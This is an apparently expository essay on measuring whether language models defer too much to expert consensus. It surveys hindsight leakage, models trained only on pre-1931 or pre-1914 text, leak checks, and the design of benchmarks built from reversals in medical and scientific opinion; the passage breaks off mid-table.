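Looking up current evidence helps somewhat. When Vladika and colleagues gave five models the abstract of the first search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, the models' scores on MedChangeQA rose by 3 to 16 points but still reached only 35 to 42 out of 100.

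More elaborate tools gave mixed results on TempoMed-Bench. With one set of biomedical search tools, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3%, but with another it fell to 76.6%. On older guidelines, it rose from 37.7% to 51.9% with the first set and 43.6% with the second. GPT-4.1's accuracy never rose by as much as 4 percentage points, and in one comparison it fell slightly. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the search returned the right guideline along with other documents that may have conflicted with it.

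Search can make a model's correct answer wrong by returning an outdated document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They gave models a single outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without it. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%, though these partly measure obedience to the prompt. The models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so they used evidence well but were bad at judging whether it still applied.

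Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document but dated the question either before or after the reversal. The models' answers changed only slightly. If the prompt also stated when the old evidence had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

Gracia found a similar pattern with errors in European Union laws. When five models had to choose between the original wording and the official correction, they picked the correction 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. When labels showed the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models picked it 99% to 100% of the time.

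A search tool should return each text with a note of any later version, correction or retraction. This works only if someone has recorded the change. There is usually a record when a guideline is revised or a paper is retracted, but often none when a hypothesis slowly loses support, as ego depletion did.

### Today's answer and yesterday's doubt

A model that accepts watch-and-wait today may only be repeating the 2025 guideline. Suppose two models now give 95% to the claim that suitable patients do as well without surgery. In 2021, one would have repeated the guideline's caution and given the claim 5%, while the other would have based its answer on the early results and given it 40%. If the claim is true, the Brier penalties for the 2021 answers would be 0.90 and 0.36. Over many such claims, that difference would show which model gave too much weight to expert opinion.

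Asking a current model to imagine that it is 2021 doesn't show what it would have concluded without the later evidence. In 22% of cases in Guan and colleagues' year-by-year test, GPT-4.1 accepted the new recommendation and rejected the old one for every year since 2000. These answers come from hindsight, though they could be mistaken for foresight. Even a perfect score on that test would show only that a model remembers what experts used to recommend. To learn whether it would have doubted the experts at the time, researchers need probabilities from a model that hasn't seen the later evidence, either because that evidence doesn't exist yet or because the model is time-limited (its training text stops before a chosen date).

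## Can a model be tested on past controversies without hindsight?

In 1920, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's proposal that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Geologists accepted a version of it in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor. To test whether a model gives experts too much weight, a researcher could ask it how probable drift was on the evidence available in 1920, and see whether its answer is closer to the geologists' view or to Wegener's. But every current model was trained on text that includes the outcome. If a model answers 80%, the researcher can't tell whether the answer reflects a good assessment of the matching fossils and coastlines or information from a modern textbook.

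Even modest hindsight leakage can spoil such a test. Suppose a model would give continental drift a 30% probability if it knew only the evidence of 1920. If its memory of the outcome multiplies the odds by ten (10 decibans), the probability rises to 81% and the Brier penalty falls from 0.49 to 0.04. The leak also hides the bias under study, because a model that would have deferred to the geologists of 1920 now appears to have recognized their error from the evidence.

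### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore later knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such prompts on three models. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces one of these prompts, which tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year and that it must assume it never learned anything later.

The prompts worked on 82.5% of direct questions about facts, such as who was president in a given year, and on 70.0% of questions about words that are new or have changed meaning. They worked on only 19.2% of questions that later events affect indirectly. For example, a model limited to information from 2018 or earlier should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened. Judging continental drift is more like the Olympics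 question than the factual ones, because the model has to assess fossils and coastlines without letting later evidence from the ocean floor affect its judgement.

Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 13% to 20% for two models that answer without reasoning. But this doesn't show that the reasoning models answered without using later information. Each question offered one answer that fits the present and one that fits the earlier date, and switching to the earlier one counted as success. A model trained on text about the postponement can infer that someone in 2018 would have said 2020, and so pass the test by using later information.

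Forecast accuracy is a stricter measure, because a forecaster who doesn't know the outcomes should make mistakes. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models more than 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with and without an instruction to use only what people knew before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, so the models had probably read the answers. The rest resolved after every cutoff. Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on the first group, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

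Part of the remaining gap could be legitimate, because the second group of questions resolved later and would be harder to predict from January 2023 even for a model that followed the instruction perfectly. Li and colleagues best address this with questions from the last quarter of 2024, which resolved before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's Brier score on them was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data. Since both models were given the same questions, the most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's training data contained the answers.

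The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics questions. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the heavy coverage of events such as elections. By the same reasoning, the outcomes of famous scientific reversals would be among the hardest to suppress.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues had the models reason step by step, at least 98% of the written reasoning didn't mention anything after the stated date, yet the gap remained. It was larger for reasoning models (0.097) than for the others (0.067). This seems to contradict the Olympics result, but the two studies measure different things. Reasoning may help a model reconstruct what people would have said at the time but not stop its knowledge of the outcome from influencing its probabilities.

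### Imitating a writer of the time

A researcher can also ask a model to answer as a person from the past. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) collected 250 passages from books of 1905–1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. Many doctors then blamed beriberi on a fungus, for example, while doctors now attribute it to poor nutrition. The researchers wrote a question to fit each passage and had three experts judge whether models' answers could plausibly have come from a writer in 1914.

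The experts accepted 64% of GPT-4o's answers and 48% of GPT-4o mini's. Extra training on about 200 of the passages raised GPT-4o mini's rate to 80%. But the experts found the task difficult and agreed with each other only 79% of the time, so the researchers ran a second test. New experts had to pick out the real passage from a set that also included three models' answers. They chose the real passage 56% of the time and the specially trained model's answer 30% of the time, compared with 25% for each by chance.

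Examples of period prose didn't get GPT-4o to write convincingly in the style of the period. When it continued passages from the same decade, a program trained to date texts mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century, whether the prompt contained one example or twenty. Some models also showed hindsight in up to a fifth of their answers, for instance by remarking that something was not yet known in 1914.

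These tests concern style and attitudes more than scientific judgement, and the models are old. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) comes closer to testing judgement. De Bernardis gave a modern model, Qwen2.5 7B, extra training on astronomy written before Copernicus, including Ptolemy and Aristotle, and then had it complete sentences about the heavens. The model used celestial spheres and epicycles in its explanations far more often than before, but among the answers in this old style, the share that placed the Earth at the centre changed comparatively little. The training mainly changed how often the model used the old style, and the model may have kept its modern knowledge.

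### Disguising the episode

Another approach is to leave the model's knowledge unchanged but stop it from recognising the controversy. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind with an open 20-billion-parameter model. In each of five episodes, three historical and two invented, the model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory.

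The model received each episode in three versions. The first used the real names. The second replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, and the third replaced the names and removed the statistics. The model answered each version 12 times, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Episode | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
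|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust, to explain why distant exploding stars look faint | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or clusters of ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer instead of judging. Relativity was still recognisable when disguised because its formula contains the factor 1/√(1 − v²), which a physicist or a language model can recognise whatever letters are used.

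Hiding the names reduced accuracy on the invented episodes from 83% to 25%, even though the model had no history of them to remember. Accuracy on the three historical episodes fell less, from an average of 89% to 64%. Hiding the names must therefore have made the task harder for some reason other than memory, perhaps because meaningful names show what each part of an explanation is for. The 25% score is also well below chance, which suggests that the model was following a misleading cue. Five episodes are also a very small sample, however many times the model repeats them.

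The task was also narrower than the one a test of bias needs, because recognising which explanation reinterprets a theory doesn't require deciding which explanation is right.

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, use a fuller disguise, restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without their field's technical terms. Disguising a controversy is difficult because the details that identify it are often the evidence itself. A puzzle about two distant regions with matching outlines and the same extinct animals is obviously about continental drift, but removing those details would leave the model no reason to believe in drift. The researcher can ask the model afterwards which episode it thinks it saw and discard the puzzles whose episode it names. As with clean reasoning, though, a model that doesn't name the episode may still have been influenced by it.

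### Training a model on old text

The remaining option is a time-limited model, trained only on text from before the controversy was settled. One of the largest, talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States.

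All of this text existed only on paper, so software had to read scans of the pages, and it made many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on ordinary scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would give the model the hindsight that the test is meant to exclude.

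Dating the text is just as hard. Library catalogues sometimes give the wrong year, and a 1960 edition of a 1925 book may have a new preface, as The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains. Levine and colleagues built a filter that removes documents containing phrases from after 1930, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

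Later knowledge can also enter during post-training. Levine and colleagues took their first sample questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers, and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. One early version answered in modern-style lists after this process. If a modern grader can pass on a modern format, it might also pass on modern scientific opinions, although nobody has shown that it did.

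Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. Before training, they stripped out library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes. For post-training, they allowed only answers made up of words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus common words such as "the". (A modern model wrote some of the questions, which people then checked.)

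Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, some of them about science, and only 0.13% comes from a collection of the Royal Society's scientific papers. A model is unlikely to judge a technical dispute well if it has read very little about it.

### Checking for leaks

A common check measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from before and after its cutoff. A language model assigns a probability P to any piece of text, and its surprise is

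surprise = −log₂(P) / number of bytes

Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* in bits per byte. A byte is roughly one letter in plain English text, so if a model gives a 100-letter description a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the surprise is 1 bit per byte. Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in TypewriterLM and other time-limited models on their own set of 2,344 dated events, while the surprise of a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, was about the same for every period.

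These curves show that the cutoffs had an effect, but they can't rule out leaks. The average can rise even if the training data included detailed accounts of one particular discovery. Recent descriptions also contain newer names and words, so a model would assign them low probability even if it could have predicted the events.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about the events directly. They used 1,744 questions that a modern Gemini model could answer, and had the same model mark the replies. An answer passed the strict standard if it gave the right year and correct information that wasn't already in the question. The looser standard didn't require the year. The table shows results for the versions of the models trained for conversation.

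| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, looser | Later events recalled, strict | Later events recalled, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

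The low figures for later events are reassuring only if a model is good at recalling its training data. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it recalled almost no earlier ones either. Dividing the last column by the looser figure for earlier events roughly corrects for imperfect recall, and suggests that leaks cover about 1.7% of later events for talkie and 3% for TypewriterLM. The true shares are probably higher, because a leaked event appears in fewer documents than a legitimate one and so is harder to recall.

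Talkie also shows why one direct question isn't enough to test for later knowledge. The Decoder reports that when someone asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie's answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Yet Levine and colleagues found some knowledge of the second war in the model. A model can apparently contain a fact and still answer as if it didn't, so a researcher who wants to use continental drift as a test case should probe for later geology in many ways, including with half-finished sentences about the sea floor.

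Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to multi-volume publications. The library's date for such a volume can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be dated before 1913. This error matters particularly for tests on science because scientific journals are published this way, so a filter that works well on novels could let in the papers that settled a controversy.

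### How much weaker the models are

Time-limited models lag far behind current ones. On a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. Qwen3 4B, a modern model smaller than either, scored 51.6%. The questions are modern, which may account for some of the difference.

The language of the questions matters too. Luo and colleagues rewrote about 2,000 questions about everyday situations to match the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3 4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A question about continental drift in today's English would therefore put a model trained on old text at a disadvantage.

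De Bernardis also trained very small models (110 million parameters) from scratch to see whether the idea of a moving Earth would emerge without Copernicus. He trained one model on general books, after filtering out passages about modern astronomy, and gave a copy of it extra training on astronomy from before Copernicus. When the models completed sentences about the sky and other subjects, 8.3% of the first model's answers and 5.7% of the second's mentioned that the Earth moves.

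The mentions of a moving Earth don't show that the models rediscovered the idea. About 94% of the answers were only partly coherent. The model that had not studied the old astronomy mentioned a moving Earth more often than the one that had, so the idea probably didn't come from reasoning about planetary observations. Some of the general books were fairly recent, and De Bernardis says he can't guarantee that the filter removed every indirect reference. The second model's answers were more often ambiguous (54%, up from 41%), but the extra training didn't make it defend an Earth-centred universe.

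### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious use of old text at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a model on everything known up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*). He regards this as a test of general intelligence.

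The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. According to 张, one of the model's answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, producing plausible physics of the period without connecting the observations.

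This failure is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. In Luo and colleagues' test, GPT-1900, by the same developer, met the strict standard on only 5.6% of the events it should have known about. The occasional success is also hard to interpret, because the prompts themselves contain hindsight. Hla could choose the photoelectric effect and the elevator from all the puzzles of physics because he knew which ones had turned out to matter.

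In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that no language model could pass Hassabis's test. He accepts that models can find patterns in data and derive consequences from assumptions. But Einstein had very little data that called for a new theory of gravity, and Zahavy thinks language models lack the mechanism for inventing new assumptions. He did not test this argument on a time-limited model.

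Results on unsolved problems count against the strongest version of his claim. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan told *Nature* that this was a real conceptual advance and that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. Hindsight can't explain the result, because nobody had the answer, but disproving a mathematical conjecture still falls short of developing a new theory of gravity.

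To test a model for bias, a researcher can state both Wegener's hypothesis and his opponents' and ask only how probable each one is. This requires much less of the model than discovery does, since it could judge continental drift fairly even if it could not have proposed the idea.

### Series of models with different cutoffs

A series of models with different training cutoffs could show whether a judgement changes when the evidence does, which a model with a single cutoff cannot. Luo and colleagues mention Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and a family of much smaller models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. The second family spans most of the argument over continental drift, but it was trained on newspapers, which presumably printed little geology.

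Series of models with recent training cutoffs exist mainly because economists want to test stock market forecasts without hindsight. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. The models predicted stock returns significantly better when they could use later text, so even models this small can benefit from hindsight. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar family that can follow instructions. Together, such families cover cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, and their largest models have about 4 billion parameters.

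A researcher could put the earlier questions about amyloid to models whose training data ends in 2005 and 2015, instead of prompting a current model to answer as if it were those years. If only models trained on reports of the successful trials gave a higher probability that removing amyloid slows cognitive decline, the change would have come from evidence and not from a prompt. But a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters may be too limited to give meaningful answers about drug trials.

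Larger models may help. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a successor to talkie at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, which should be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much more capable than talkie, though still far less capable than current models.

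### Is a wrong answer bias or lack of ability?

Suppose talkie gives continental drift a 10% probability. It may be reproducing the view of the geologists of its time, or it may be unable to follow the argument about fossils. A current model could follow the argument easily, but its training data includes the answer. He et al. describe their clean models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound, and results on past controversies should be read the same way. If a time-limited model that passes the leak checks favours Wegener's theory for good reasons, that is strong evidence of independent judgement, but agreement with the geologists is only weak evidence of bias.

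Levine and colleagues' modern twin of talkie can help to separate the two. It has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computing, but on modern web text. The twin did better than talkie on standard tests of knowledge, and removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers.

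The comparison controls for size, design and computing, but not for scanning errors, the mix of subjects or writing style, which differ along with the cutoff. The twin was also trained on text about plate tectonics, so a correct answer about continental drift shows nothing about how well it weighs evidence.

An invented dispute would be more useful, because neither model could have seen it in training. If both models fail to recognise that the evidence favours the minority side, models of this size probably can't do the task, and talkie's low probability for drift is not evidence for or against bias. If only talkie fails, the cause is something in its training, which could be garbled text as easily as deference to authority. If talkie handles the invented dispute well and still gives drift a low probability, lack of ability becomes a less likely explanation. The researcher could then remove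 any mention of geologists' opinions from the question and check whether talkie's probability for drift rises.

A better comparison model would be trained on modern text with the same mix of subjects and a similar number of scanning errors. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a time-limited one only in its cutoff. They had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and tested whether this changed how moral the participants thought people in the past had been. The two models differ in size and conversational skill as well as knowledge. Neighbouring models in a yearly series come closer to differing only in cutoff, because they share a size and training method and differ mostly in one year of text.

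Current models can also be tested without hindsight, and with no disguise or special training, on controversies that are still unsettled when the models are released. The release date is a safer limit than the stated knowledge cutoff, provided that nobody later adds information to the model's instructions or lets it search the web. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the cutoff, and that developers don't guarantee the cutoff date. The drawback of this approach is that many scientific questions take years to settle, and by then the model will be out of date.

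## How should a test built on changed expert opinion be designed?

A collection of famous reversals in expert opinion makes a bad test. The experts were wrong in every case, as the geologists of 1920 were about continental drift, so a model can score well by doubting whatever experts accept, without judging any evidence.

### The selection trap

Suppose that 80% of the claims that experts accept survive later testing and 20% do not. Each of three imaginary models gives every accepted claim the same probability, whatever the evidence. The table shows their Brier scores on four selections of claims.

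| Constant answer | All claims | Survivors only | Reversals only | Half survivors, half reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1825 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.4525 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

On all claims, 80% is the best constant answer because it matches the true survival rate. A model that always answers 30% does much worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. On reversals alone, the 30% model scores very well and the model that always answers 95% scores very badly, although each gives the same answer whatever the claim. A set made only of claims that survived has the opposite fault, since it rewards a model for giving every claim a high probability.

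Adding one survivor for each reversal isn't enough. The 30% model still does best of the three in the last column, because accepted claims fail half the time in this sample instead of a fifth of the time. The researcher can correct this by counting each survivor 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each reversal 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. The 95% model's score is then 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.1825, the same as on all claims.

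The usual baseline of 0.25 is too easy to beat here, because answering 80% for every claim scores 0.16. A model's score is evidence of judgement on these claims only if it is below 0.16.

### How often do accepted claims fall?

The weights depend on the survival rate, and nobody knows that rate for science as a whole. Cochrane's reviews give a rough idea for medicine. In the data that Vladika and colleagues collected, reviewers had considered 1,535 questions more than once and changed their verdict on 512, or 33%. If we also include the 12,122 questions they had considered only once, and count them all as unchanged, the share drops to 3.7%.

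The 33% figure is probably too high for medical questions in general, because Cochrane often updates a review in response to new evidence. The 3.7% figure is probably too low, because it counts questions that nobody has revisited as unchanged. Earlier studies that Vladika and colleagues cite found that 20% to 30% of Cochrane reviews change their conclusions.

Catalogues of medical reversals cover only cases where a new trial contradicts an established practice. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) lists 396 of them. Calculating a rate also requires the number of established practices that researchers tested. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* gives that number for cancer. Of 1,542 randomised trials in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, 495 tested established practices,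 and 64 of those are listed as reversals. That is 13% of the tests of established practice, but only 4% of all the trials. The 13% figure may be too high for cancer treatment as a whole, because researchers have more reason to test a practice they already doubt.

Single findings in social science fail much more often. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers used new data to repeat studies from 164 papers and got a significant result in the same direction 49% of the time. The effects they found were less than half as large as the original ones. But publication in a journal doesn't mean that a field has accepted a finding, so we can't infer from these results how often a consensus fails.

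### Reversals and filled gaps

Some changes in expert opinion provide an answer where there was none, rather than reversing an earlier one. In 2011 Cochrane reviewers wrote that only large, well-run trials could show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. In 2011 there was no expert consensus for a model to overweight, so 50% would have been a reasonable answer.

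In Vladika and colleagues' data, the most common change was from insufficient evidence to a verdict. Only 115 questions, or 7.5% of those that reviewers considered more than once, switched between "supported" and "refuted". A researcher who counted all 512 changes as reversals would overestimate how often experts had been wrong by a factor of more than four.

Changes from a definite verdict to "not enough information" are hard to score because the reviewers lost confidence in a claim that may still be true. One solution is to leave them out of the main score and ask the model another question, such as "Will the next Cochrane review still support this treatment?" That question has a clear answer in every case, but it tests how well a model predicts reviewers' opinions, so the researcher should report the results separately.

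### Draw the sample before looking at the outcomes

To avoid selection bias, the researcher picks a date, such as the end of 2010, and finds a list of claims that existed then. The list could cover every treatment that a group of guidelines recommended, or every Cochrane review that reached a definite conclusion. The researcher draws claims from the list at random before anyone looks up what happened to them.

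Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should then write the questions, because a writer who knows that a drug later failed may describe it a little more doubtfully. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models write the questions from economists' published plans for their experiments, without access to the results. The models wrote 14,103 questions for 39 papers, and 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained after Vivalt matched them to reported results and checked them. Losing nine in ten questions is harmless only if the lost ones would have been about as hard as those that remain, so a study should report how many it lost at each step.

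The evidence in the prompt must also date from the chosen day, because later versions of a record can leak the outcome. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of trials, shows planned enrolment while a trial is running and actual enrolment once it has ended. For a trial that stopped early, the actual figure is the number of patients who joined before it stopped. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) examined 675 late-stage cancer trials and found a median of 296 patients in completed trials and 96 in stopped ones. Dividing actual by planned enrolment ranked completed trials above stopped ones with an AUROC of 0.755, where guessing scores 0.5. Planned enrolment alone scored 0.455. The registry keeps every earlier version of each record, so a researcher can avoid this leak by using the version from the chosen day.

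(The model's own knowledge of the outcomes is a separate problem, which time-limited models and disguised episodes only partly solve.)

### Match reversals with survivors

Reversals are rare, and checking claims takes time, so a researcher may want to keep all the reversals in the sample but only some of the survivors. The researcher should then match each reversal with one or more survivors from the same field and date that had similar expert support. If the reversals came mostly from nutrition and the survivors from physics, a model could separate them just by rating nutrition claims as less reliable.

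If the aim is to learn whether a model can detect weaknesses that experts missed, researchers should not match claims on the quality of their evidence. Such matching would pair each reversal based on small observational studies with a claim based on similar studies, so a model that rightly gives less weight to those studies would score no better for doing so.

The AUROC can be calculated directly from matched pairs, because it doesn't depend on the share of reversals in the set. The Brier score and calibration do depend on that share, so they need the weights described above.

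### Record what experts thought and decide what counts

If nobody polled experts at the time, researchers can estimate expert opinion from the strength of a guideline's recommendation, or have readers who don't know the outcome grade papers from the period. Asking experts today what they believed in 2010 risks introducing their own hindsight bias.

The researcher must also decide in advance what would settle each claim. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which reports the replications of those 164 papers, compares thirteen ways of judging success, and the success rate ranges from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the method. A researcher who chose the method after seeing the models' answers could make almost any model look well calibrated.

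Fezzi shows how much the definition of success can matter. By the broadest definition, which counts every trial that ran to completion, 75.4% of the cancer trials succeeded. A stricter definition counts only stops for lack of benefit as failures and leaves out other stopped trials, which raises the rate to 94.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the trials well by both definitions, with AUROCs of 0.923 and 0.931. Its Brier score was much better than a constant forecast's by the broad definition (0.101 against 0.193), but worse by the strict one (0.089 against 0.057).

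A trial can also fail even though the drug works. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) points out that a trial's success depends on its statistical power, its choice of endpoint and the sponsor's strategy, as well as on the size of the drug's effect. Suppose a model is rightly 95% sure that a drug works, and that the trial has an 80% chance of showing a significant benefit if the drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. The right forecast for the trial is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.025 = 76%. A researcher who scores the 95% against the results of many such trials will wrongly conclude that the model is overconfident by 19 percentage points.

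### Score by level of support, with enough claims

With these records, the researcher can group the claims by expert support and compare the model's average probability in each group with the share of claims that survived. Suppose the model gave an average probability of 95% to claims with more than 90% support, of which 80% survived, and 60% to claims with 50% to 70% support, of which 58% survived. The model's estimate would be 15 points too high in the first group and 2 points too high in the second, as we would expect from consensus overweighting. General overconfidence can produce a similar pattern, so the researcher would still need the regression on expert support described earlier.

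A test with 100 claims can detect only large errors. If 80 of 100 independent claims survive, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. A model that gave them an average probability of 95% was clearly too confident, but one that gave them 85% may have been right. Detecting that five-point error reliably would take more than 400 claims. Splitting the 100 claims into four equal groups by expert support widens the margin to about 16 points in each group.

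Even these figures assume that the claims are independent. If amyloid turns out not to cause most cases of Alzheimer's, dozens of claims about amyloid could fall together. For n claims in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, the effective number of claims is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 claims fall into groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide about as much information as 33 independent claims, and the margin of error grows from 8 points to about 14. A study that reports only the number of questions can therefore look much more precise than it is. Vivalt's 1,459 questions come from 36 papers, so Vivalt gives each paper equal weight and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole papers.

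Some tests have too few cases, however the cases are counted. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model reached an F1 score of 77%. If the score treats successful replication as the positive class, predicting success every time would reach 78%.

### When the new opinion is wrong too

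A reversal shows that experts changed their minds, but it doesn't show that they were wrong before. The cancer catalogue began with 68 possible reversals. Later systematic reviews confirmed 20, refuted four and were inconclusive on three, and nobody had pooled the evidence on the other 41. So the reviews supported the old practice in four of the 24 cases where they gave a clear answer.

Errors like these make well-calibrated models look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 95% to each claim in a group and 95% of them are true, but the researcher records the wrong outcome for one claim in 20. The recorded survival rate will be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, which is lower than the model's 95%.

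Claims that nobody retests cause the opposite error, because the false ones are counted as having survived. Researchers can limit both problems by including only claims that later faced a strong new test, whatever the result, and by using that result as the outcome instead of the new expert opinion. They can also repeat the analysis on claims where the later evidence is much stronger than the earlier evidence. If the model's apparent bias disappears for those claims, mistaken reversals may have caused it.

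### Record the probabilities now

The forward version of the test avoids hindsight altogether. A researcher asks a model about trials, replications and experiments whose results are not yet published, stores the answers, and scores them when the results arrive. The scores remain valid even if the developer has withdrawn the model by then. To test whether the model gives too much weight to expert consensus, for example on the coming amyloid trials, the researcher would also poll specialists and ask the model each question with and without the poll results.

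Researchers should store the full replies and the exact model version. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026, Google's service supplied Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. The AUROC for that request rose from 0.815 a few days earlier to 0.868.

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public platform that runs this kind of test on drug trials four times a year. Before each three-month window opens, anyone can submit predictions made with any method, including web search. The platform then scores them on trials whose first results appeared during the window.

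The hard part is finding out when a result first became public, because official registries can lag by years. The platform uses several language models and search systems to look for earlier traces in papers, press releases, financial statements and blogs. When the researchers checked 50 trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each, they found an earlier trace for only one trial, in a LinkedIn post with a blurry photograph of a conference poster.

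### What models predicted about trials

Fezzi's results show how much a score can drop when the outcomes are new. Given only a trial's design, the four models returned the trial's exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the 675 older trials, so they had clearly memorised many of them. Fezzi then tested the models on trials whose final status appeared only after certain dates. The table gives the AUROCs with enrolment left out.

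| Model | 675 older trials | 136 trials final from December 2025 | 43 trials final from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
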